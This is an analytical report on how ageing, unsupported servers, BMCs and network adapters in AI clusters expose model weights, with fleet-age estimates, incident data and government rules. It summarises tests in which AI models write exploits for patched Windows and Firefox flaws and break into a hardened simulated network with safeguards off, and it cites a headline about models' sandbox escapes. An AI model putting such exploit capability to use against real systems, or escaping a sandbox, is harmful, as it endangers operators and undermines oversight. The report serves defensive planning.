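The next step is to estimate what share of a fleet has passed a given age. Suppose an operator's yearly purchases grow by a factor *G*, so that *G* is 1.5 for growth of 50% a year. The operator keeps every machine for *L* years, and security support ends when a machine is *s* years old. Purchases *a* years ago were then G⁻ᵃ times today's. Adding up purchases from age *s* to age *L*, and dividing by all purchases from age zero to age *L*, gives:

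share older than *s* years = (G⁻ˢ − G⁻ᴸ) / (1 − G⁻ᴸ)

Without growth, *G* is 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The share is then (L − s) / L.

| Support ends at age | Service life | No growth | 50% growth a year | Purchases double every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6 years | 16.7% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 5 years | 8 years | 37.5% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| 3 years | 6 years | 50.0% | 22.9% | 11.1% |

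The first row uses the five-year support period that several vendors count from end of sale and the six-year service life that large operators commonly assume. The last row is closer to what late buyers of Supermicro servers get. A two-year error in the support date changes the result more than a two-year error in the service life, at least for a growing fleet.

Growing a fleet lowers the share of unsupported equipment without removing any of it. Suppose two operators each bought 100 servers six years ago and still run them, although they no longer receive security fixes. One operator bought another 100 every year and now has 600 servers. The other doubled its purchases every year and now has 6,300. The original servers make up a sixth of the first fleet and one sixty-third of the second. The average age is about three years in the first fleet and 1.3 years in the second, which makes the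 second operator look much safer even though it has just as many unsupported servers.

If the second operator keeps doubling its purchases, its unsupported share will stay at 1.6%, but the number of unsupported servers will double every year and reach 3,200 in five years. If its purchases level off instead, the share will rise to 16.7% in the same period.

### One job on a hundred servers

Large AI jobs use many servers at once, so even a 1.6% share of unsupported servers can affect most such jobs. If unsupported servers were spread randomly across the fleet, the chance that all 100 servers in a job were supported would be 0.984^100, or about 20%. The job would therefore include at least one unsupported server about 80% of the time. At a share of 4.8%, that figure would exceed 99%.

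The assumption of random placement is the weak part of this calculation. Operators usually buy clusters in blocks with the same server, GPU and network adapter throughout. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), a count of publicly known clusters, lists many of the largest under a single GPU type, such as 42,000 H200s at CoreWeave and 23,536 GH200s in JUPITER, a German supercomputer. A training job also runs best on identical GPUs, because the slowest one holds up the others.

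If every job ran inside one matched block, the chance of a job using any unsupported equipment would fall from 80% to 1.6%. All 100 servers in those affected jobs would be unsupported, so the average would remain 1.6 unsupported servers per job. A job that drew its servers from ten blocks of different ages would have about a 15% chance of including at least one unsupported block.

Matched blocks are better for the defender, mainly because an operator can find an old block from its purchase date and move valuable weights off it. Finding individual old servers scattered through a fleet requires a record of every machine.

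Real clusters probably fall between the two cases, and nearer the matched blocks. The exceptions are the machines that many blocks share, such as storage servers, management servers and management network switches, which may stay in service longer than the GPUs. Suppose a cluster depends on 20 such machines (an illustrative figure), each with an independent 3% chance of being unsupported. The chance that at least one is unsupported is about 46%, even if every GPU server is new. An inventory limited to GPU servers could therefore miss much of the problem.

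### Where NVIDIA's chips fall on the curve

The most quoted growth rates are the wrong ones to use for *G* because they measure computing power, and newer chips have more of it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. More recently, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the computing power sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI counts one B200 as about two and a half H100s and one A100 as less than a third of an H100. An A100 therefore counts for an eighth as much as a B200, although an old server's BMC may be just as useful to an intruder as a new one's.

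Epoch AI's estimates of chip numbers are more suitable. The table sums the quarterly estimates for NVIDIA chips, including the reduced versions for China.

| Sold in | A100 generation | H100 generation | Blackwell | Total | Reach age five in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, from February | 0.73 million | 0.04 million | None | 0.77 million | 2027 |
| 2023 | 0.29 million | 1.01 million | None | 1.29 million | 2028 |
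| 2024 | None | 3.63 million | 0.20 million | 3.84 million | 2029 |
| 2025, to October | None | 1.24 million | 2.34 million | 3.58 million | 2030 |

After adjusting for the missing months, sales grew by about 70% a year on average between 2022 and 2025. With five years of support and a six-year service life, the formula gives an unsupported share of 3.0%. If sales had grown 2.5-fold each year, the share would have been 0.6%.

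The estimates are fairly reliable for the newer chips. NVIDIA's chief executive said the company had sold four million H100-generation and three million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and about 2.5 million.

Chips already more than five years old are harder to count because Epoch AI's unit estimates start in 2022. An older Epoch AI series tracks the total computing power of NVIDIA chips by generation from 2017 to the end of 2024. In that series, sales of the A100's generation through the end of 2021 were about 42% of its 2022 sales. Applying that ratio to the unit estimates gives roughly 310,000 A100s from before 2022. Added to the chips in the table, they would make up about 3% of the total, close to the formula's result. If NVIDIA has kept selling chips at its 2025 rate, the share is now nearer 2%.

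That figure could be too low for two reasons. First, the older series implies more than twice as many A100 sales in 2022 as the newer estimates do, so the 310,000 might really be about 700,000. Second, the older series' total for the end of 2024 still includes V100-generation chips with the computing power of about 650,000 V100s. Nearly all of these chips are now more than five years old, and they would add about four percentage points if none had been retired. But some surely have been, since Microsoft's cloud withdrew the V100 in 2025.

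Many more chips will soon reach the same age. About 770,000 of the chips in the table turn five in 2027, and 3.8 million in 2029. By the end of 2029, chips from 2024 would make up about 15% of a fleet with a six-year life if yearly sales stayed at the 2025 rate, or about 6% if sales grew by 50% a year. The number of chips sold grew only about 14% from 2024 to 2025, so strong growth in computing power does not guarantee the lower figure.

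Lists of known clusters give little idea of where the old chips are. Air Street Press counted 460,904 GPUs of the H100's generation in use in July 2026, about a tenth of the H100s and H200s that Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA had sold. It counted only 41,208 A100s, less than a twentieth of those sold since 2022. Many of the uncounted A100s are probably in ordinary cloud fleets, which Air Street Press leaves out when the cloud company does not disclose its numbers. Old equipment may therefore be less visible to outsiders than new equipment.

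These figures cover only NVIDIA, whose chips account for over 60% of AI computing power. Age is a weaker indicator of support for Google's and Amazon's own chips, because those companies decide how long to keep fixing them.

### Estimates by type of cluster

The average for all NVIDIA chips may not apply to the machines that hold the most valuable weights. The five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Their newest clusters are also much younger than the average university system.

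The ranges below are judgements for late 2026, based on the age estimates and vendors' support periods. Nobody has checked them against an inventory. A server counts as unsupported if security support has ended for its BIOS, BMC, network adapter or GPU.

| Type of cluster | Typical GPUs | Judgement: share of servers unsupported | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier training clusters | H100 generation and Blackwell, installed since 2024 | Under 1% | Fairly high |
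| Older inference fleets | A100s, and H100s bought before 2024 | 5–25% | Low |
| Academic and resold systems | V100s, A100s and second-hand H100s | 20–50% | Low |

The table leaves out equipment with slow vendor support, such as the DGX A100. Including it would raise all three figures. IDC's *Find It Before They Do* (2026), which Cisco sponsored, likewise warns that devices can be vulnerable before their last day of support.

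#### New frontier training clusters

The largest training clusters are too new for many of their servers to have lost support. Since xAI's Colossus 1 opened in 2024, the record for computing power in a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Even the first servers installed at Colossus 1 will not be five years old until 2029.

Most of OpenAI's data-centre capacity is also recent. It grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so even if the company retired nothing, only about a tenth was more than two years old by then. Some outside forecasters expect five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would reduce the pre-2024 share to less than 4%.

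Pre-2024 equipment would be a larger share of OpenAI's chips than of its power, because an A100 and its share of the server draw less than half as much power as a GB200 does, according to the figures used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). This equipment might therefore be up to 8% of OpenAI's GPUs. Most of it would still be under five years old, but much of it is likely to remain because OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts.

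The estimate of under 1% applies to the GPU servers and excludes expired driver branches. It does not cover shared storage and management equipment, which might be older if the operator built the cluster in an existing data centre.

#### Older inference fleets

The estimate for inference fleets depends heavily on how many A100s they contain. In Epoch AI's older series, NVIDIA had sold about a quarter of the A100 generation's computing power by the end of 2021 and more than four-fifths by the end of 2022. If a fleet acquired its A100s at the same pace and retired none, about a quarter of them would now be more than five years old, and more than four-fifths would be by the end of 2027.

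A fleet that also included H100s would be younger. Of the A100- and H100-generation chips NVIDIA sold before 2024, about 13% are now more than five years old, and about 46% will be by the end of 2027. This age distribution is the main reason for the 5–25% range, and also why the range will soon be out of date.

Some servers, such as NVIDIA's own A100 servers, keep vendor support past the age of five. Others, from makers with shorter policies, may lose it sooner. The errors from using a five-year cutoff partly cancel out, but there is no good way to tell which is larger without knowing who made the servers.

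Some of today's training clusters will have new users when they move into this group. Colossus 1 has already changed users, because Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of it from xAI.

#### Academic and resold systems

Universities generally can't increase their purchases as quickly as AI companies, so old machines remain a larger share of their fleets. With no growth and five years of support, the formula gives an unsupported share of 16.7% for a service life of six years and 37.5% for eight. The lower end of the judgement allows for some growth, and the upper end allows for machines that lost support sooner.

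Research papers offer some evidence that older chips remain in use. Air Street Press projects 15,327 mentions of the A100 in AI papers for 2026, compared with 9,823 for the H100 and H200 combined. Mentions of the V100 fell by 34% and of the P100 by 36%, so researchers are moving away from them. Papers are an imperfect guide because many do not name the chips used and one cluster can appear in hundreds of them.

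National supercomputers are a partial exception. They are usually built from matching hardware and have exact public records, so their support dates should be easier to establish than those of a department's mixed collection of servers. But matching hardware can also lose support all at once.

Resold servers are likely to have the longest support gaps relative to the time their new owners use them. If a server is installed in 2023, sold in 2027 and retired in 2031, and its security support ends in 2028, it goes without fixes for three of its eight years in use. All three fall within the second owner's four years, so that owner runs the server without fixes for three-quarters of the time.

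Many academic and resold systems run models that anyone can download, so stealing their weights would matter little. The estimate matters most for the smaller number of systems that hold private weights, such as second-hand servers on which a start-up trains its own model.

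## What attacks and exploit tests show about ageing equipment

Unsupported equipment endangers model weights only if attackers can exploit it. Incident records are the best evidence of what attackers already do, but most concern devices at the edge of ordinary company networks. Tests of AI models' ability to exploit vulnerabilities give some idea of how fast and cheap attacks may become, but few involve server hardware.

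### State attacks on unsupported edge devices

In February 2026 CISA, the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that states were using edge devices that their makers no longer support to break into networks, stay there and steal data. The agencies listed load balancers, firewalls, routers and the gateways that let staff connect remotely.

The three agencies are in a good position to know that states attack this way. However, they describe no specific attack and give no count, so the warning does not show how common such attacks are or whether the attackers would have found another way in without an unsupported device.

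### Cisco's 40% figure

Eric Wenger of Cisco's policy office wrote that nearly 40% of the 100 vulnerabilities attackers targeted most in 2025 affected end-of-life devices. The figure comes from the annual review by Cisco Talos, the company's threat research group. In its summary of the review, Talos ranks vulnerabilities by their share of the year's attacks but does not explain how it decided which ones affected end-of-life devices.

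How Talos counted matters because many flaws affect both new and old products. One of the most-targeted flaws of 2025 was in Log4j, an open-source component used in programs of all ages. If Talos counted every flaw that affects at least one end-of-life device, the 40% is weak evidence of how often attackers hit unsupported equipment. If it counted only flaws that vendors had left unfixed, the figure is much more worrying. Either way, the figure is a share of vulnerabilities, and the share of attacks or victims could be quite different.

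Another Cisco speaker, named Marshall, made a stronger claim in a discussion on Cisco Talos's website, saying that 40% of the flaws were effective because organisations were running end-of-life devices. Wenger's wording does not support that causal claim. Cisco sells replacements for old network equipment, and its policy staff have used the figure to press European regulators and American policymakers. Still, the security company VulnCheck found a similar share among the vulnerabilities attackers exploited in 2025, so Cisco's interests probably do not explain the number.

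Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old* reports that about 23% of the vulnerabilities in the same review directly affected network devices such as firewalls. Even if all of those devices were past their end of life, roughly 17 of the nearly 40 end-of-life vulnerabilities must have been in other equipment or in software that many products share.

Attackers also began targeting new flaws very quickly. According to Cisco Talos, React2Shell became public in December 2025 and was the most-targeted vulnerability of the year by the end of that month. Talos concludes that attackers now care less about a flaw's age than about how exposed and exploitable it is, and how close it is to the systems that control access. Old components with those qualities are attractive targets, but many old components lack them.

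### From routers to BMCs and network adapters

Attacks on internet-facing routers are a poor guide to how often someone will attack an unsupported BMC or network adapter, because an attacker can usually reach those components only after breaking into the operator's network.

Two other findings about edge devices apply better to AI clusters. According to Cisco Talos, attackers favour edge devices, especially those without endpoint detection (software that watches a computer for signs of an intruder). BMCs and adapters usually lack it too, because such software runs on the host's operating system. Talos also found that attackers favour systems that control access to other systems, as BMCs and management servers do in a cluster. Attackers have exploited a BMC flaw, the MegaRAC login bypass, though this doesn't show that they did so inside an AI cluster.

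Neither the agencies' warning nor Talos's summary mentions stolen model weights, so they don't show whether anyone has taken a model through an unsupported component. A victim might have missed the theft or kept quiet about it. The argument that a model could be stolen this way is based on what each component can reach and on attacks against similar devices elsewhere.

### Tests on browsers, Windows and a hardened network

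An N-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that is already public. Until recently, writing one often took weeks of expert work. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives some older examples. In 2017, the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in remote-access equipment, took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

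Xiao and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how much the company's models could shorten that time. They gave the models recent fixes for the Firefox browser and the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and asked for working exploits. The models had access to Firefox's source code, but for Windows they had only the compiled programs and some public information about them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

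In a broader test, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no way in left on purpose, and told models to take control of the Windows systems in the network's research section. AISI announced the results in December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Test | Target | Most successful model | Successes | Time or cost |
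|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox patches | 18 fixed flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine | Claude Mythos Preview | 8 | About 12 hours for all eight |
| Windows patches | 21 fixed flaws in the kernel | Claude Mythos Preview | 8 | $15,700 for all eight |
| ExploitBench | 41 fixed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Claude Mythos Preview | 21 | Up to 300 turns per attempt |
| ExploitGym | 898 fixed flaws in Chrome's engine, Linux and other open-source software | Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | Two-hour limit per flaw |
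| Zero Energy | A hardened network | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | Median of 15.4 hours and $168 |

The Windows result is the most relevant of the patch tests because Windows is closed source, as hardware firmware often is. Mythos Preview's exploits cost about $2,000 each, so an OC2 attacker on RAND's scale (one capable person with up to $10,000) could afford about five. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the model would have finished all eight exploits before a typical managed Windows computer received the patch.

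Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 13 of those 14, and it used one rated "unlikely" to take full control of the machine. This is a concern for owners of equipment that gets only critical fixes, because vendors may leave open flaws that an AI model can use if they judge flaws by how hard a human would find them to exploit. However, Microsoft's ratings measure the likelihood of exploitation, and vendors' severity scores may be more reliable.

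All the patch tests were easier than a real attack in some respects. The Firefox exploits worked on the JavaScript engine alone, without the rest of the browser's defences. The Windows exploits only work if the attacker can already run programs on the machine, and ExploitGym's main results come from runs with several protections switched off. A real attacker also has to find a target, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

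However, the prices from June are probably too high for the best models now, because models have improved since then. GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, though its version of the test may differ from the one used for Mythos Preview in May. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, reports that the model found and exploited new flaws in mobile devices and widely used software that its predecessor had missed. Anthropic has also released stronger models, including Mythos 5.2 in November, which is better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

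The Zero Energy test gives the clearest evidence of what the newest models can do. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first success by any model on a much easier test, a small and weakly defended network.

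A median run fits within the $1,000 budget of OC1, RAND's category for hobbyists, but comparing cost alone overstates what such an attacker could do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats: it had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was there to respond to the intrusion, and one of Windows' main password protections was off. The systems also lacked any patches from September onwards. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the network was more than two months behind, much like a slowly patched cluster.

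Zero Energy contained none of the old equipment that builds up in real networks. The strongest models can evidently break into a well-defended network without exploiting such equipment. AI may therefore make more attackers like the most capable states, which gain little when vendor support ends.

### Tests on firmware

AI models have done much worse on the firmware of real devices. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the public identifiers of 30 known flaws in internet-connected devices such as routers. The models had to find the firmware, get it running and trigger the flaw. They succeeded in 8 of the 150 combinations of model and flaw (5.3%), with three attempts at each. In 45.3% of runs, the model wrote its own imitation of the vulnerable device and attacked that instead.

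The main obstacle was getting the firmware to run without the device. Twelve of the 16 successful runs involved just two flaws. For one flaw, the firmware could run directly on the test computer's processor, and for the other, the maker offered a version for virtual machines.

He and colleagues did not test the strongest models, but weak general hacking ability does not seem to explain the low score. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, slightly more than Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but it reproduced only one flaw in 30 on ReproBench. Differences in tools and safeguards between the two tests may account for some of the gap.

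*VEXAIoT* (2026) reports a much higher success rate, with AI agents succeeding in 189 of 200 attacks (94.5%). The agents attacked IoTGoat, practice firmware deliberately built with known weaknesses, so ReproBench is the better guide to real equipment.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes similar difficulties with real firmware. The agents could not reliably pinpoint vulnerabilities unless a human told them how to validate their findings. They also asked the researchers to buy devices for testing.

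A serious attacker can buy a copy of the target hardware to practise on, and an ageing model may be easier to afford than a new one because old servers and adapters tend to get cheaper as owners replace them. The difficulty of running firmware without its hardware therefore protects old equipment less than ReproBench's low success rate suggests.

AI models can find many firmware flaws when they have the source code. In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) searched three open-source root-of-trust projects for flaws. A root of trust is a small, protected component that checks other firmware before letting it run. One of the projects, Caliptra, is for data-centre chips. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as new security bugs.

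The researchers tested whether the system could find bugs and did not attack any real hardware. Some of the bugs would help only an attacker who had another advantage, such as physical access to the chip. Using Gemini 4 Argon, the system found only 17 of 34 bugs that the developers had already fixed. Five scans with a smaller model turned up 25 issues, 16 of which appeared in only one scan, so an attacker who can pay for more scans will find more bugs.

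Vendor support cannot fix some of these flaws. A manufacturer cannot change a chip's circuits or its boot ROM, the first code the chip runs, after making it, so a serious flaw in either lasts as long as the chip does. MacDonald and colleagues' system now checks proposed code changes in three root-of-trust projects, so future chips may have fewer such flaws than chips already in service.

### How a patch can expose an older product

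Attackers can compare software before and after a fix to find the flaw, then look for it in unsupported products that contain the same code.

The ConnectX-4 variant that missed NVIDIA's last update may be exposed in this way. The lighttpd flaw is a clearer case, because anyone could have studied the web server's published fix for years before Intel declined to update its affected server.

Products with the same name may not share a flaw. The older product may lack the affected feature, as some of NetApp's older storage servers did in the MegaRAC case, or the vendor may have rewritten the code. The important change can also be hard to find in a large update, though AI models are well suited to this kind of search.

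Faster exploits affect supported and unsupported equipment differently. The table compares an exploit finished 30 days after a flaw becomes public with one finished after one day. The delays before each fix are illustrative.

| Server | Days until fixed or retired | Days exposed if the exploit takes 30 days | Days exposed if it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly patched | 14 | 0 | 13 |
| Patched after six months | 180 | 150 | 179 |
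| Unsupported, with a year left in service | 365 | 335 | 364 |

The promptly patched server goes from safe to exposed for almost two weeks, while the unsupported server's exposure grows from 11 months to 12. For unsupported equipment, the lower cost probably matters more than the greater speed. A human expert might not have spent weeks on a server model that few companies own, but an attacker with a particular target might well spend $2,000 on it.

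AI is also increasing the number of patches that attackers can study. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that Linux kernel developers had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Owners of unsupported Cumulus Linux switches have to work out for themselves which of those flaws affect their equipment. Many of the flaws will be in parts of Linux that the switches do not use, or in code newer than the version they run.

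Vendor support is still useful even if AI models can break into fully patched systems, because it limits how long attackers can use a flaw. Once someone notices an attack on a supported product, the vendor can fix the flaw for every customer. Vendors can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and only supported products get those fixes.

### AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

The NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI tools would increase the number of attacks on systems without security fixes. Field evidence is recent and mixed. On 3 November 2026, officials said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

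These two statements may be compatible. Attackers can use AI to look for exposed passwords and other simple mistakes, which would increase the number of AI-assisted attacks even if none exploited the new flaws. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses it had seen attackers exploit were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI made the attackers faster, cheaper and more thorough.

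The test results match the field reports on speed and cost. But AISI saw models devise their own techniques on Zero Energy, which the NCSC has not reported from real attacks. One likely reason is that the attackers use weaker models. AISI tested some of the strongest available models with their safeguards off, whereas the NCSC describes attackers using cheap open models or illegally resold access. In earlier AISI tests, DeepSeek's open V4-Pro model performed about as well on cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.5 could trigger only 2 of the 18 flaws and exploited none.

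This difference may not last long. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027.

The NCSC finds current AI-driven attacks noisy and easy to spot, but it only learns about attacks that somebody has noticed. In AISI's tests, Zero Energy had automated protection but no staff to investigate alerts, so the results don't show whether a good security team would have stopped the models. The results also don't show how well the models would do against the BMC of an AI server.

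### The case for worrying about passwords first

Some evidence suggests that stolen credentials and badly separated networks are a bigger danger than old hardware. Sophos (2026) found in a ransomware survey that identity, which includes stolen passwords and accounts, had become attackers' main way in for the first time in more than three years. Sophos sells security products, but its finding fits with Cisco Talos's description of the theme of 2025 as "identity, identity, identity".

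Patching does little against an attacker who has stolen an administrator's password, because they can log in to a fully patched baseboard management controller (BMC) as easily as an unsupported one, without an exploit. If the management network is properly separated and its passwords are safe, an outsider will struggle to reach even a very old BMC.

In AISI's test, a configuration mistake in Zero Energy's router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines in front of them, according to Zorz. The mistake remained even though AISI had built the network with a security company and the NCSC had helped review it.

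That mistake also weakens the sceptical argument, because it shows how easily isolation can fail. An operator that relies on isolation to protect an unsupported BMC has to keep it free of errors for as long as the BMC is in use. Some flaws, such as the MegaRAC login bypass, also let attackers in without a password.

The records behind the sceptical case also mostly cover attacks by criminals who can pick the easiest of thousands of victims. An attacker who wants a particular company's model can't switch to an easier victim, and has more reason to try an old BMC or adapter if the company protects its passwords and networks well. For most organisations, passwords and network separation probably matter more than the age of their hardware. The sceptical case is weakest for AI companies that have already secured both, some of which hold the most valuable model weights.

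## When to replace, isolate or reassign ageing equipment

None of the main government rules on ageing equipment requires an AI company to remove an unsupported BMC or network adapter from a cluster that holds model weights. The American rules apply to federal agencies, the European one applies to manufacturers, and the British advice is not binding. An operator can still adopt their deadlines and definitions instead of inventing its own.

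### CISA's two directives

On 5 February 2026, CISA issued directive 26-02 on unsupported edge devices, the same day as its joint warning with the FBI and the NCSC. The table gives the deadlines listed in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate*.

| Deadline | What a federal agency must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update unsupported software and firmware to a supported version, if there is one |
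| May 2026 | Send CISA an inventory of the devices it has that appear on CISA's list |
| February 2027 | Remove listed devices whose support has ended, and extend the inventory to all edge devices that have lost support or will within 12 months |
| August 2027 | Remove every unsupported edge device it has identified |
| February 2028 | Run a permanent process that finds devices a year before they lose support and removes them in time |

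The last stage is the most useful for an AI company to copy because it removes equipment before support ends rather than afterwards. CISA allows two years to reach this stage, which suggests it expects the inventory to be hard.

The directive covers civilian agencies and some of their contracts, including those for services hosted on an agency's behalf. It exempts services bought through FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, so it does not cover a company that sells an AI model to agencies that way. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* quotes a definition of edge devices that includes switches, but CISA is concerned with equipment at the boundary of a network, so a switch between two racks of GPUs would probably not count. The definition does not mention BMCs. CISA had not published its list when Decipher's *US Gov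 Directive Cracks Down on Unsupported Edge Devices* (2026) appeared, so outsiders could not check their equipment against it.

CISA cannot force agencies to obey its "binding" directives, according to CyberScoop, though agencies usually try to. CISA has also ordered faster removals in an emergency. In 2025, when attackers were exploiting flaws in Cisco firewalls, it issued *ED 25-03*, which required agencies to upgrade the devices they were keeping and disconnect those past their end of support. An operator with unsupported equipment should expect to face that kind of choice at short notice.

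Directive 26-04, from June 2026, covers flaws that have a patch. It sorts them by four tests: whether the vulnerable machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control. Agencies must fix a flaw that meets all four within three days and check whether anyone has already exploited it. Other flaws must be fixed within two weeks or two months, according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*, or can wait for the next upgrade. Agencies have to meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026.

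The first test is poorly suited to AI clusters. Even the MegaRAC login bypass would not meet it on a properly separated management network, so an agency might have more than three days to fix that flaw. An operator adopting the scheme to protect model weights could instead test whether the machine can reach the weights.

Critics doubt that agencies can meet the deadlines. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities and is quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can keep to them. CISA replies that at one large agency, which CISA chose, only 1% of vulnerabilities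 fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

Ordinary practice is much slower. CyberScoop cites Verizon's finding that in 2025 organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix a vulnerability on CISA's list, and fully fixed only 26% of the listed vulnerabilities. Operators of AI clusters may do better because their servers are so alike that they can test an update once and install it on thousands of machines, though they have to interrupt the machines' work to install it.

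Wiley Rein also notes that the guidance for 26-04 does not address flaws that have no patch. Directive 26-02 covers that situation only at the network edge, so neither covers an unsupported BMC inside a cluster, even for a federal agency.

### Advice from Britain and Canada

In May 2026 the NCSC told British organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI tools uncover old flaws. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wanted them to patch internet-facing systems first and work inwards. Without giving a deadline, he wrote that organisations would have to replace technologies that can no longer get updates "or bring them back within support", as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports. The second option matters for AI hardware because new software can often bring an expired driver branch or switch operating system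 back into support.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Obsolete products* advises organisations to start planning a replacement when the vendor announces end of sale, and accepts isolation only as a temporary measure with a set replacement date. It also warns that AI makes software insecure sooner, "sometimes well before official end-of-support dates". The centre gives no figures for this, but a simple calculation below gives a similar result for owners who patch slowly.

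### The European duty to support products

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of these rules that could lengthen vendor support. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that sells a product with digital elements in the EU must fix vulnerabilities in the product for as long as it is expected to be in use. The minimum is five years, unless the product is expected to be used for less time. The law's preamble names motherboards, microprocessors and switches as products that often stay in use longer and should therefore get longer support. In July 2026 the European Commission published guidance that treats five years as a minimum rather than the default, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The guidance is not legally binding, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes.

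Several of the Act's other duties address problems that AI hardware has today:

- The manufacturer must state the month and year in which support ends at the time of purchase. Dell publishes no such dates for its PowerEdge servers.
- Support must cover the product's components, including those from other companies. A server maker could not simply blame its BMC supplier for a missing fix.
- Security updates must be free and come "without delay". HPE currently reserves BIOS updates for customers with a warranty or contract.
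- Each update must stay available for at least ten years, or until support ends if that is later.

A buyer who ordered a server in its last week on sale would get at least five years of fixes, unless the manufacturer could show that customers would use it for less time. Supermicro now promises three years from the end-of-life announcement.

The Act does little for equipment already in clusters. It exempts products that reached the market before 11 December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them later. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities, even in older products, but they do not have to fix the older ones. Orrick explains that designing a product before the deadline does not exempt it, so a switch from 2021 that is still on sale in 2028 should be covered.

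The Act has two further gaps. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on different terms for a tailor-made product, and the largest AI companies order a lot of custom hardware. The Act also covers products that a manufacturer supplies to a user, but not services that the user reaches remotely, so it probably does not apply to Google's TPUs, which customers only rent.

### How many flaws are open at once

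None of these rules indicates how much worse an unsupported component is than one whose owner patches slowly. A rough calculation can. Suppose researchers find *r* flaws a year in a component, the owner installs each fix *p* days after the flaw becomes public, and attackers have a working exploit after *e* days. Each flaw is then open to attack for *p* − *e* days, or for no time at all if the owner is faster than the attackers. The average number of exploitable flaws open at any moment is:

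open flaws, supported = r × max(0, p − e) / 365

After support ends, no more fixes come and the flaws pile up. If the component has been without support for *t* days, and *t* is longer than the owner's usual patch delay, the number is:

open flaws, unsupported = r × (t − e) / 365

The table uses an illustrative rate of four flaws a year. That is not far from the rate for the DGX A100's BMC, where nine of the flaws fixed in January 2026 had identifiers from just two years. The last column doubles the rate of discovery.

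| Component | 4 flaws a year, exploit in 30 days | 4 flaws a year, exploit in 5 days | 8 flaws a year, exploit in 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, patched in 14 days | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Supported, patched in 43 days | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Supported, patched in 90 days | 0.66 | 0.93 | 1.86 |
| Unsupported for one year | 3.7 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| Slowly supported, fixed after three years | 11.7 | 11.9 | 23.9 |

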